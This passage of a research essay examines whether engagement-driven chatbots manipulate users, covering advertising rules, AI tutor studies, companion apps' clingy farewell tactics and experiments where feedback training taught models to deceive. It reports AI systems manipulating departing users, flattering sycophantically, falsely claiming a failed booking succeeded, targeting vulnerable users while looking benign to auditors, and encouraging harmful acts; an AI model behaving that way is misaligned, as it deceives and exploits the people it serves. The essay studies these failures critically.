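Some people also want a chatbot that plays on their feelings. Readers buy novels that keep them up at night, and a companion that never seemed to care whether its user came back might be dull. But a person can enjoy a character's pleading on Sunday afternoon and regret giving in to it at one o'clock on Monday morning. A company that wanted to respect both preferences could add a setting, "Let Mia ask me to stay", leave it off by default and let users set a bedtime. If few people turned the pleading on, the claim that they wanted it would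 look doubtful.

### OpenAI's rules for advertisements

OpenAI has published detailed rules meant to make its advertising open. The company promises to label advertisements, keep them visually separate from answers and never let them influence those answers. The advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its reply unless the user shares it. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but no conversations. In its January statement, OpenAI also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and it was still making that promise in October.

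Some of the other rules changed during the year. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counted four changes since March. The table compares what OpenAI told users when it announced and launched the advertisements with what it told them in October.

| | January–February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which advertisement comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors |
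| Where advertisements appear | Below answers | Below answers and, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Who may see them | Logged-in adults | Also people who have not logged in |
| Topics without advertisements | Sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics | Sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics |

The word "personal" matters because a general question about vitamins looked off limits to advertisers under the earlier wording but may not be under the later one. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), which the company updated on November 20, also lets approved American advertisers promote dietary supplements, health insurance, credit cards and personal loans, case by case. It still bans ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps, adult companion apps and political causes.

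The same policy keeps advertisements out of conversations that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. This goes beyond requiring advertisements to be open and useful. A labelled advertisement for a bereavement counsellor might be useful to a widow, but OpenAI forgoes it, apparently accepting that people should sometimes not have to deal with a seller at all.

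The rule depends on software that can recognise such moments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how a language model could do so reliably among billions of personal questions. OpenAI says its safeguards take into account how central a subject is and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive situation, so a passing mention may not be enough to block an advertisement. It concedes that no review system is perfect. The rule also covers only where advertisements appear, not how the chatbot should treat a user who has become dependent on it.

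The promise about time is also narrower than it may sound, because it does not mention other measures of engagement, such as messages or return visits. OpenAI openly pursues results in advertising, and most campaigns now either bid per click or use systems that look for likely buyers.

OpenAI is also becoming more involved in persuading users. It bans advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's voice in a way that could mislead users, but MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now rewrite advertisers' headlines to make them more relevant. The ad label remains accurate because a seller is still paying, but OpenAI, which promises impartial answers, may have written the headline that appears below them. OpenAI said in August that it would also explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, but did not explain what those would be.

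### Sunstein's narrower legal right

Company rules can change four times between March and August, which is a reason to put some of them into law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation that would cover only some forms of it. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. His proposal extends to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", which means making something needlessly hard to discourage people from doing it.

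This approach would naturally target a companion app that hid its cancellation button behind six sad messages, but not the florist or a shopping chatbot that said "Great question!" The law often has to draw a line across a gradual scale, as it does with speed limits, so it could do the same here even if Cohen is right that manipulation shades gradually into harmless influence. The free tutor could also stay in business, because this approach restricts methods rather than sources of income.

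A narrow right would do less about the problem that conflict-of-interest rules address. A regulator can photograph a hidden cancellation button, but it would find it much harder to show that a chatbot mentioned a student's streak instead of her bedtime because the company earned more that way. A narrow right might not cover such a mild message anyway. Users would still have to do much of the work of protecting themselves.

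### What users and markets have to do

Openness protects users only if they can tell which words someone has paid for. With ChatGPT, they have to recognise the advertisements and be right to assume that the rest of the reply is independent. They can't check that independence themselves because, as the NYU Stern Center points out, they have no access to the training that could have tilted an answer towards a product. Outside auditors could apply Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence, but only if companies give them access.

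Labels also have to work, which means a user must notice the word "Sponsored", understand that a seller paid for what follows and give it less weight than she would give disinterested advice. OpenAI said in March that its measures of consumer trust had not changed since the test began and that few people dismissed the advertisements. It gave no figures. Even if the result is accurate, it is hard to interpret, since people might trust ChatGPT as much as before because the labels reassured them or because they did not notice the advertisements.

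The defence also assumes that manipulative products lose users to competitors. For that to happen, users would have to recognise the manipulation, dislike it and have somewhere better to go. Some large chatbots carry no advertisements, so people who object to advertisements have alternatives. Leaving is harder for someone whose chatbot has two years of notes about her work and family. It is harder still for someone attached to a companion chatbot, because if the app makes it painful even to say goodnight, cancelling will be painful too.

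Competition could even encourage manipulation. Akerlof and Shiller argue that when a trick is profitable, a seller who refuses to use it tends to lose business to one who will. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye could lose everyone who resents it and still make more money, if enough of the others stayed for another hour and bought something.

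## Whether emotional encouragement from AI tutors helps students

The case for letting a free tutor encourage its students depends on whether encouragement helps them. It might keep students working on problems they would otherwise have abandoned, or help them do better on tests. If so, a ban would deprive them of that help. But encouragement might only make students like the tutor. The company would still benefit, because people renew and recommend products they like, but students would get little beyond a more pleasant time studying.

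The defence of commercial persuasion depends on the product being useful, and researchers can measure whether encouragement helps students. Evidence can't settle every part of the dispute, though, because lying to a student about her score is dishonest even if it raises her marks.

### How little students use AI tutors

An AI tutor can only help students who talk to it, and many hardly do. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling students would spend their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Students could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching.

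The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Estimates for Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, are similar, so the tutor may have added nothing. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers and clicks on suggested prompts, with some requests for jokes.

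One student, in the researchers' paraphrase, demanded the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". That student seems to need encouragement at least as much as an explanation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations from an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers built lessons around the chatbot, and students used it in pairs. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice but worse on a later exam without it.

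None of these trials varied how warmly the chatbot spoke, so none isolates the effect of emotional appeals. In Tennessee, students received the exercises and the tutor together. In Sierra Leone, they also had a teacher in the room, and Google credits teachers with providing the "relational foundation" for learning. The students there who were already strong in maths gained most, and Google suspects that motivation is one of the barriers for those who start behind.

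Encouragement from people can get children to use an AI tutor more. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools and after-school programs. Nearly half of the children who worked alone never opened it, despite having time set aside. Others worked beside a human helper, who motivated them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers raised weekly use by about one minute in one district and four in the other, and children read 71% to 80% more stories.

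Engagement with the tutor rose 80%, but reading scores did not improve. Most children still used it for far less than the 30 minutes a week that the company behind it recommends. The company could still have used the rise in engagement to market the tutor.

### What students do after a kind reply

*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined what students wrote immediately after a chatbot encouraged them. The study used 16,851 exchanges from an undergraduate artificial intelligence course where students could ask a chatbot for help with programming assignments. A language model labelled the exchanges, and two people independently labelled a sample of 150 as a check.

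The analysis covers 1,718 moments when one of 152 students was still confused after an earlier explanation. The chatbot acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement in 198 of these moments, and gave an example, analogy or comparison in 90.

| The chatbot's reply | Student seemed to understand next | Student was still confused next |
|---|---|---|
| With encouragement or sympathy | 10.1% | 31.3% |
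| Without encouragement or sympathy | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| With an example, analogy or comparison | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Without an example, analogy or comparison | 11.2% | 26.4% |

The study found no detectable link between encouragement and either outcome after adjusting for the reply's length and use of examples. The odds ratio for understanding was 1.03, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.67. If 11.9% of students understand without encouragement, this interval means that between about 8% and 18% would understand with it. The study could therefore have missed a useful benefit or a real harm. For continued confusion, the odds ratio was 1.16, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.68.

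Examples did better than encouragement, roughly doubling the odds of understanding. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with a 20% reduction in those odds. The average reply was 442 words long, so some students may not have read as far as the encouraging sentence.

These are correlations. The chatbot may have offered sympathy mainly to students with the hardest problems, which would hide any benefit. Sharmin and colleagues also treated a change of topic as a sign of understanding, so a student who gave up and asked about something else could count as a success. They looked only at the next message, so they couldn't detect whether encouragement helps by bringing students back the following day.

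Students' frustration often passes quickly, so it is easy to give a tutor too much credit for relieving it. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) covers 16,986 turns of conversation between PyTutor, a chatbot that teaches programming, and 261 students at MIT and two other American institutions. Three language models rated the feeling in each turn, labelling 22% of the students' turns as confusion and 9% as frustration. The counts behind these percentages imply about 8,500 student turns, so the total of 16,986 apparently includes the tutor's replies.

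When a student's mood was rated in the lowest third, it had left that third by the next turn 51% of the time, and 29% of the time it had risen to the highest third. Low moods did persist a little, since they would have left the lowest third about two-thirds of the time if each mood were unrelated to the one before. No human checked the ratings, which are guesses about feelings from text. But if they are roughly right, a tutor that consoled every frustrated student might appear to cheer up half of them with a single message, even if the consolation did nothing. Only a comparison with similar students who received no consolation could show whether it worked.

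### Praise from a machine

Encouragement may also work differently when students think it comes from software. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that a human was tutoring them in one session and an AI in the other, although the same human wrote the replies in both.

Students' median ratings for enjoyment and for connection with the tutor were higher when the tutor was labeled human. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 27 students, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. The human label made some students work harder but made others worry about making mistakes or asking too many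 questions. The experiment did not test whether students learned more.

Some students doubted computers' praise long before they had chatbots. Vu and colleagues cite two 2009 papers by Lipnevich and Smith, who told students that feedback on their essays came from either an instructor or a computer. The label had little effect on the students' performance. But some who believed that a computer had written the feedback discounted its praise, because they assumed it was programmed to be equally positive to everyone. That doubt is reasonable when the praise is generic, such as "You're a star!", but less so when the computer accurately reports last week's score.

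*The Future of Feedback* (2026) describes the evidence on praise as mixed, with effects that depend on the kind of praise, who gives it and who receives it. AI could praise effort, strategy or improvement more systematically than teachers often do, but students may find its praise less authentic.

Students also differ in the tone they want from a chatbot. *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (Jung, 2026) surveyed 38 online students and found that 37% preferred an encouraging coach, 32% a calm mentor and 26% a direct problem-solver. One interviewee thought extra empathy "would feel fake", while another wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the stress before offering help. Encouragement could therefore help some students and irritate others even if its average effect is zero.

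### What human tutors changed in an AI's drafts

Experienced tutors evidently think that tone matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 practised maths online. Some received help by text chat, either from a human tutor alone or from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

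The tutors edited 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. About 181 of those edits (19.5%), or 5% of all drafts, adjusted the persona or tone. Tutors added personal touches and removed emojis, which one tutor said came across as "a bit fake". More than twice as many edits (44.3%) changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. In those cases, the tutors responded to the student's impatience by letting them move on.

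Students who had help from LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who saw only a prewritten hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

The trial can't show whether the changes in tone helped, because the researchers did not randomly send some students the unedited drafts. It also tells us little about how students respond to encouragement from a machine because, according to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the tutor as human.

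### Experiments on encouragement itself

Researchers could isolate the effect of tone by giving some students an encouraging tutor and others a neutral one. The few such experiments are small or measure something other than learning. In *EDEN* (2024), 31 Mandarin speakers practised English with a chatbot. One group received no empathetic feedback, another received stock phrases and a third received feedback adapted to the learner. The researchers measured how supported the learners felt and how their reported perseverance changed, but not how much English they learned.

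*Persuasive AI Feedback*, by Alsaiari and Baghaei, reports a pilot study in which 521 students on a web design course mostly did the minimum that counted towards their grade. The paper also describes a plan for a larger randomised test of praise, reminders and emojis in AI feedback on students' work.

Two other studies, as summarised by Sharmin and colleagues, come closer to measuring results. In one, feedback with praise and emojis left students less angry and demotivated than neutral feedback did, but not necessarily more engaged or better at the work. In the other, praise improved students' shallow retention but did no more than neutral feedback for deeper learning, such as applying an idea to a new problem. So far, encouragement seems to improve students' feelings more reliably than their results. A sceptic about commercial tutors would expect this, but the same pattern could appear if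 encouragement did help learning, by too little for these studies to detect.

*StudentBench* (2026) offers indirect evidence from students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, so a human presence was not essential. But these students had accepted an invitation to be tutored, which suggests they were already fairly motivated, and the AI tutors may also have encouraged them.

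### Avatars that promote greener shopping

Emotional appeals may change a single choice more easily than they help someone learn. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an animated avatar about sustainable shopping. The avatars were a beluga whale describing changes to its Arctic home, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The avatars and the chatbot all had the same facts about packaging.

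Afterwards, people who had talked with any of the avatars chose more sustainable products in an on-screen shopping task than people who had used the text chatbot or had no conversation. The avatars' estimated advantage was almost the same over the text chatbot (0.40 to 0.60 in the statistical model) as over no conversation (0.40 to 0.61), so the text chatbot seems to have had very little immediate effect on people's choices.

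However, the four avatars did not differ significantly from one another. The unnamed woman's script had none of the whale's emotional testimony, so the advantage may have come from the voice and face instead. About two months later, 287 people returned, some after having had another session. Among the avatar groups, only the whale's still chose significantly more sustainable products than people who had had no conversation, although its results were not clearly better than those of the other avatars.

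Participants in the study chose a refill pouch on a screen, and nobody bought anything. The study gives a reason to test spoken tutors against typed ones, but its result may not apply to tutoring, because choosing a pouch takes a few seconds and learning fractions takes weeks.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools

A tutor that encourages students at the right moment has to judge how they feel, and European law restricts some ways of doing that. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Act's preamble, the main reasons for the ban are that such systems rest on weak science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that schools and employers have power over the people they would monitor.

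The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes this limit, but Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, does not state it. Under the guidelines, a school may not use a tutor that infers boredom from a webcam or frustration from the rhythm of a student's typing, but it may use one that infers frustration from the words "I give up." The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article more broadly.

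The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, so general monitoring of students' stress or wellbeing does not count as a medical or safety reason. Under the guidelines, a person may choose to use a language app that infers emotions from biometric data outside an educational institution, but her school may not require her to use it.

One of Jung's prototypes is a text chatbot that infers when a student is frustrated, displays "Noticing frustration..." and becomes more encouraging. Under the Commission's reading, a European school could still use it if it worked only from what students wrote, but not if the developer added a webcam to improve its guesses.

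Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act does not limit what a tutor says after it has inferred a student's emotions. A text-based tutor may praise a student, console her or tell her how sad it would be if she left, unless it breaks the Act's separate ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm. A tutor can also send guilt-inducing messages to every student without inferring anyone's feelings.

### A trial that would settle the matter

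Oreopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students on a maths platform. As students logged in, the researchers randomly assigned them to do exercises with an AI tutor or the same exercises without one. They also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, students took a short test on material they had practised and material they had not.

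Among students who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on practised material from the first exercise. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the corresponding unpractised material. If a whole AI tutor has such a modest effect, its tone alone is likely to have an even smaller one.

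A trial of encouragement could give every student the same tutor and the same explanations, and change only the sentence that follows a mistake:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "This problem uses the same step as the ones you did last week." |
| Fitting encouragement | "You solved four of these six last week, and this one uses the same step." |
| Generic praise | "You're a star! This one uses the same step as last week's." |

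Replies should be the same length in every group, since length may itself affect understanding. In the group that receives fitting encouragement, the software should take the score from the student's record and, if the score is discouraging, say something else that is true. Researchers could add a group whose tutor says it would be sad if the student left, but an ethics committee should not allow this with children.

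The researchers would record whether students attempted another problem after a mistake, how much they liked the tutor and how they did on a test without it a week later. They would then withdraw the tutor for a month, test the students again and see who still practised voluntarily. Students who learn to rely on praise may stop working when it stops, much as students in Bastani's study did worse once they lost GPT-4. Before each test, students would also predict their scores, to show whether the praise had made them overconfident.

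The trial would have to be large. For the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

students, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,570 students in each group, and for 0.05 they would need about 6,300. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce these numbers, while assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise them. A study with ten students in each group, roughly the size of *EDEN*, can reliably detect only an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3.

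If fitting encouragement raised scores a month after students stopped using the tutor, a ban on emotional appeals would measurably reduce learning. If it raised only the tutor's ratings, students would lose little under a ban. The most troubling result would be that generic praise kept students practising as long as fitting encouragement did, but left them overconfident and no better at maths. A company that earned more from longer sessions would then have no commercial reason to prefer honest, fitting encouragement.

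## Whether earning from attention produces emotional manipulation

Critics of engagement-driven chatbots have to show that these products manipulate people in practice, and that they do so because it makes money. A company that earns more when lonely users stay up late has a motive to keep them up, but many businesses have motives they don't act on. Most restaurants don't water down their soup, for example, even though it would save money. Much of the evidence about chatbots comes from the end of the conversation, when the user wants to leave and the company would gain if she stayed.

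### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or simply close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. People were more likely to say goodbye when they had exchanged more messages, and in some of the longest conversations more than half did.

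Users who say goodbye to a chatbot are often keen users, and the goodbye signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment.

To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers audited six popular ones. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, and then send a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

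PolyBuzz answered departing users with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish never did. The latest version of the paper reports the average for the first five, 37.4%, while an earlier draft reported 43%. Chai probably accounts for the change, because the other four average 43.4%. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31.2%. All of these averages obscure wide differences between apps, as PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's.

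The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The table combines results from the audit and two later experiments, in which people received or read replies using each tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time in chat after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
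| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraining the user, usually in role-play | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
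| Ignoring the goodbye | (continues the conversation) | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

### What a clingy goodbye earns and costs

Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. They included 3,458 American adults after exclusions, though the paper's abstract gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit. People could then press a button to end the conversation immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

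All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The hint at "one more thing" worked best. People who received it sent another 3.6 messages on average, almost 16 times the neutral group's 0.23. (The paper's headline figure of 14 apparently counts only the increase.) The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone in the neutral group wrote anything further. The hint also kept people talking to Jessie for an extra 82 seconds.

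Curiosity explained the additional engagement after the hint. Anger explained why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, although it did not keep them in the chat longer. They typed short protests, such as "You can't stop me". Enjoyment did not explain the additional engagement under any tactic. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that she was leaving. Many were polite, and one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

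Guilt explained none of the effect, but guilt usually depends on closeness, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The result is weak evidence about whether the line "I exist solely for you" would work through guilt on someone who has confided in the same companion every night for two years.

The second experiment tested the hint again with 1,160 people and varied how long they chatted before saying goodbye. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after 15. Average enjoyment was about the same with and without it.

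These tactics could still be bad business if they drove customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer and restraining the user all raised the intention to quit. Claiming to be hurt and restraining the user also made people more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. Neither the hint nor telling users they were leaving too soon significantly raised the intention to quit.

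The most effective tactic carried no measurable penalty, which weakens the argument that competition will punish manipulative products. A company that tested all five tactics would probably drop the grabbing and keep the hint. However, participants rated only a few lines from an app they weren't using, and a person who meets the same hook every evening may tire of it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a talk abstract, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation once they perceive a manipulative intention, so this effect protects only users who see what the hook is for.

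### Whether the money explains the replies

Flourish is the strongest evidence in the audit that business models matter. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning its legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues predicted beforehand that it would not manipulate people when they said goodbye. It never did in 200 goodbyes, which shows at least that a companion app can be warm without pressuring users to stay.

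But Flourish differs from the others in more than its income. Its makers designed it for mental health, and its users talk to one supportive companion. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. These can be jealous boyfriends or vampires, and a character who grabs a departing user by the arm may be playing the role as written. That would not excuse the company, which chooses which characters to display, but users' taste for melodrama would then explain some of the replies.

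Comparing the other five apps doesn't settle the question either. All five sold premium features. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertisements at the time, while Replika and Character.ai did not. The apps with advertisements included the two most manipulative of the five, but also the least manipulative. With so few companies, almost any difference between them could explain why some apps were more manipulative than others.

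The audit also doesn't show what designers intended. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or patterns the models learned elsewhere. A language model trained on thousands of romance novels may produce "You're leaving already?" without any encouragement. GPT-4o played the users, so the 37.4% rate is for short, artificial conversations, and the abstract's phrase "1,200 real farewells" is misleading. Real users say different things, and the apps may treat someone who has paid for two years differently from a new account.

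A better test would follow one app through a change in how it makes money. If a companion app switched from selling extras by the session to charging a flat fee, and its goodbyes became less clingy while its model and characters stayed the same, the new pricing would be the most likely explanation. Companies could run this comparison privately between their own free and paid tiers.

### How training can teach manipulation nobody asked for

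A training score that rewards engagement can make a chatbot clingy within a few rounds. Suppose that a companion answers 5% of goodbyes with a hook and the rest with a plain good night. Users write back to 60% of the hooks and 20% of the plain replies. The developer keeps every reply that got an answer, trains the model to imitate those, and repeats the process. Hooks are three times as likely to survive each round, so the odds of a hook triple:

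| Round of training | Odds of a hook | Share of goodbyes with a hook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

The numbers are invented, and real training is messier. On Klenk's indifference account, the result is manipulative even if nobody at the company thought of or approved a hook.

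Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed something similar using users' approval instead of their replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took a small, safety-trained model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded agreement. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the ticket-booking tool had failed.

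Williams and colleagues got their most worrying result when they made only 2% of the users in a therapy setting gullible or overdependent and had the rest give sensible ratings. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely registered the change. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good advice.

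Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to veto bad conversations often helped, but in the booking case it led the chatbot to replace lies about the ticket with a subtler tactic, asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

The ratings came from other language models, so these experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. The models were also small and are now old. Williams and colleagues point out that the underlying problem is flawed feedback, which a better training method would exploit more effectively.

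In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested commercial goals more directly by training two small models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media posters. The models wrote competing messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training favoured the winning messages. False or harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models.

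The effect of training on honesty varied by model and task. After training, one model's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's sales pitches also became more successful, and misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In that model's social media posts, however, disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, so competing for attention doesn't always make a model less honest. El and Zou also mostly measured false information rather than emotional pressure. Their closest measure of emotional pressure was inflammatory political language, which increased. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so what it learned from a simulated audience carried over to them.

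### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt within days and then restored the previous version of the model.

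OpenAI's explanation resembles the experiments. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

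Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the model anyway because those users were pleased, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to hold back a release.

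Both sides of the dispute about business models can cite this episode. It shows that a large company can accidentally make its product more manipulative by giving people what they rate highly. But ChatGPT did not yet carry advertisements, so removing advertisers would not have prevented the mistake, although OpenAI still had subscribers to please.

Claude, which also carries no advertisements, shows the same tension. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or take over decisions that should express their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' fantasies of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, a few of whom later regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

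Sharma and colleagues found that severe distortion of users' beliefs, the most common type of severe risk, was possible in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings without correcting for this would reinforce the risky behavior. Sharma and colleagues also allow for the more charitable explanation that people sometimes simply want to be told what to do.

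Measures of engagement have the same flaw as ratings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient also preceded longer conversations. People who were already absorbed may have drawn such messages out of the chatbot, but a developer who rewarded length would reinforce the messages either way.

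Distressed users may be the most exposed to sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models become more sycophantic when a user's message carries emotional context. The paper describes this as a strategic adjustment to sustain engagement, but measuring replies can't establish that, since a model trained to comfort people might respond the same way. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), like Voinea and colleagues, argues that companies should be held accountable for foreseeable tendencies like this, whether or not they intended them. After April 2025, no large developer could plausibly claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

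### What happens to users over weeks

An extra 82 seconds is a trivial harm by itself, but months of such conversations could leave people dependent on a chatbot and lonelier than before.

In an early trial published in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Since participants decided for themselves how much to chat, the second finding could equally mean that lonely people chat more, though people often quote it as evidence of harm.

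The most informative trial so far varied how friendly the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like a friend. The researchers call the warmer versions relationship-seeking.

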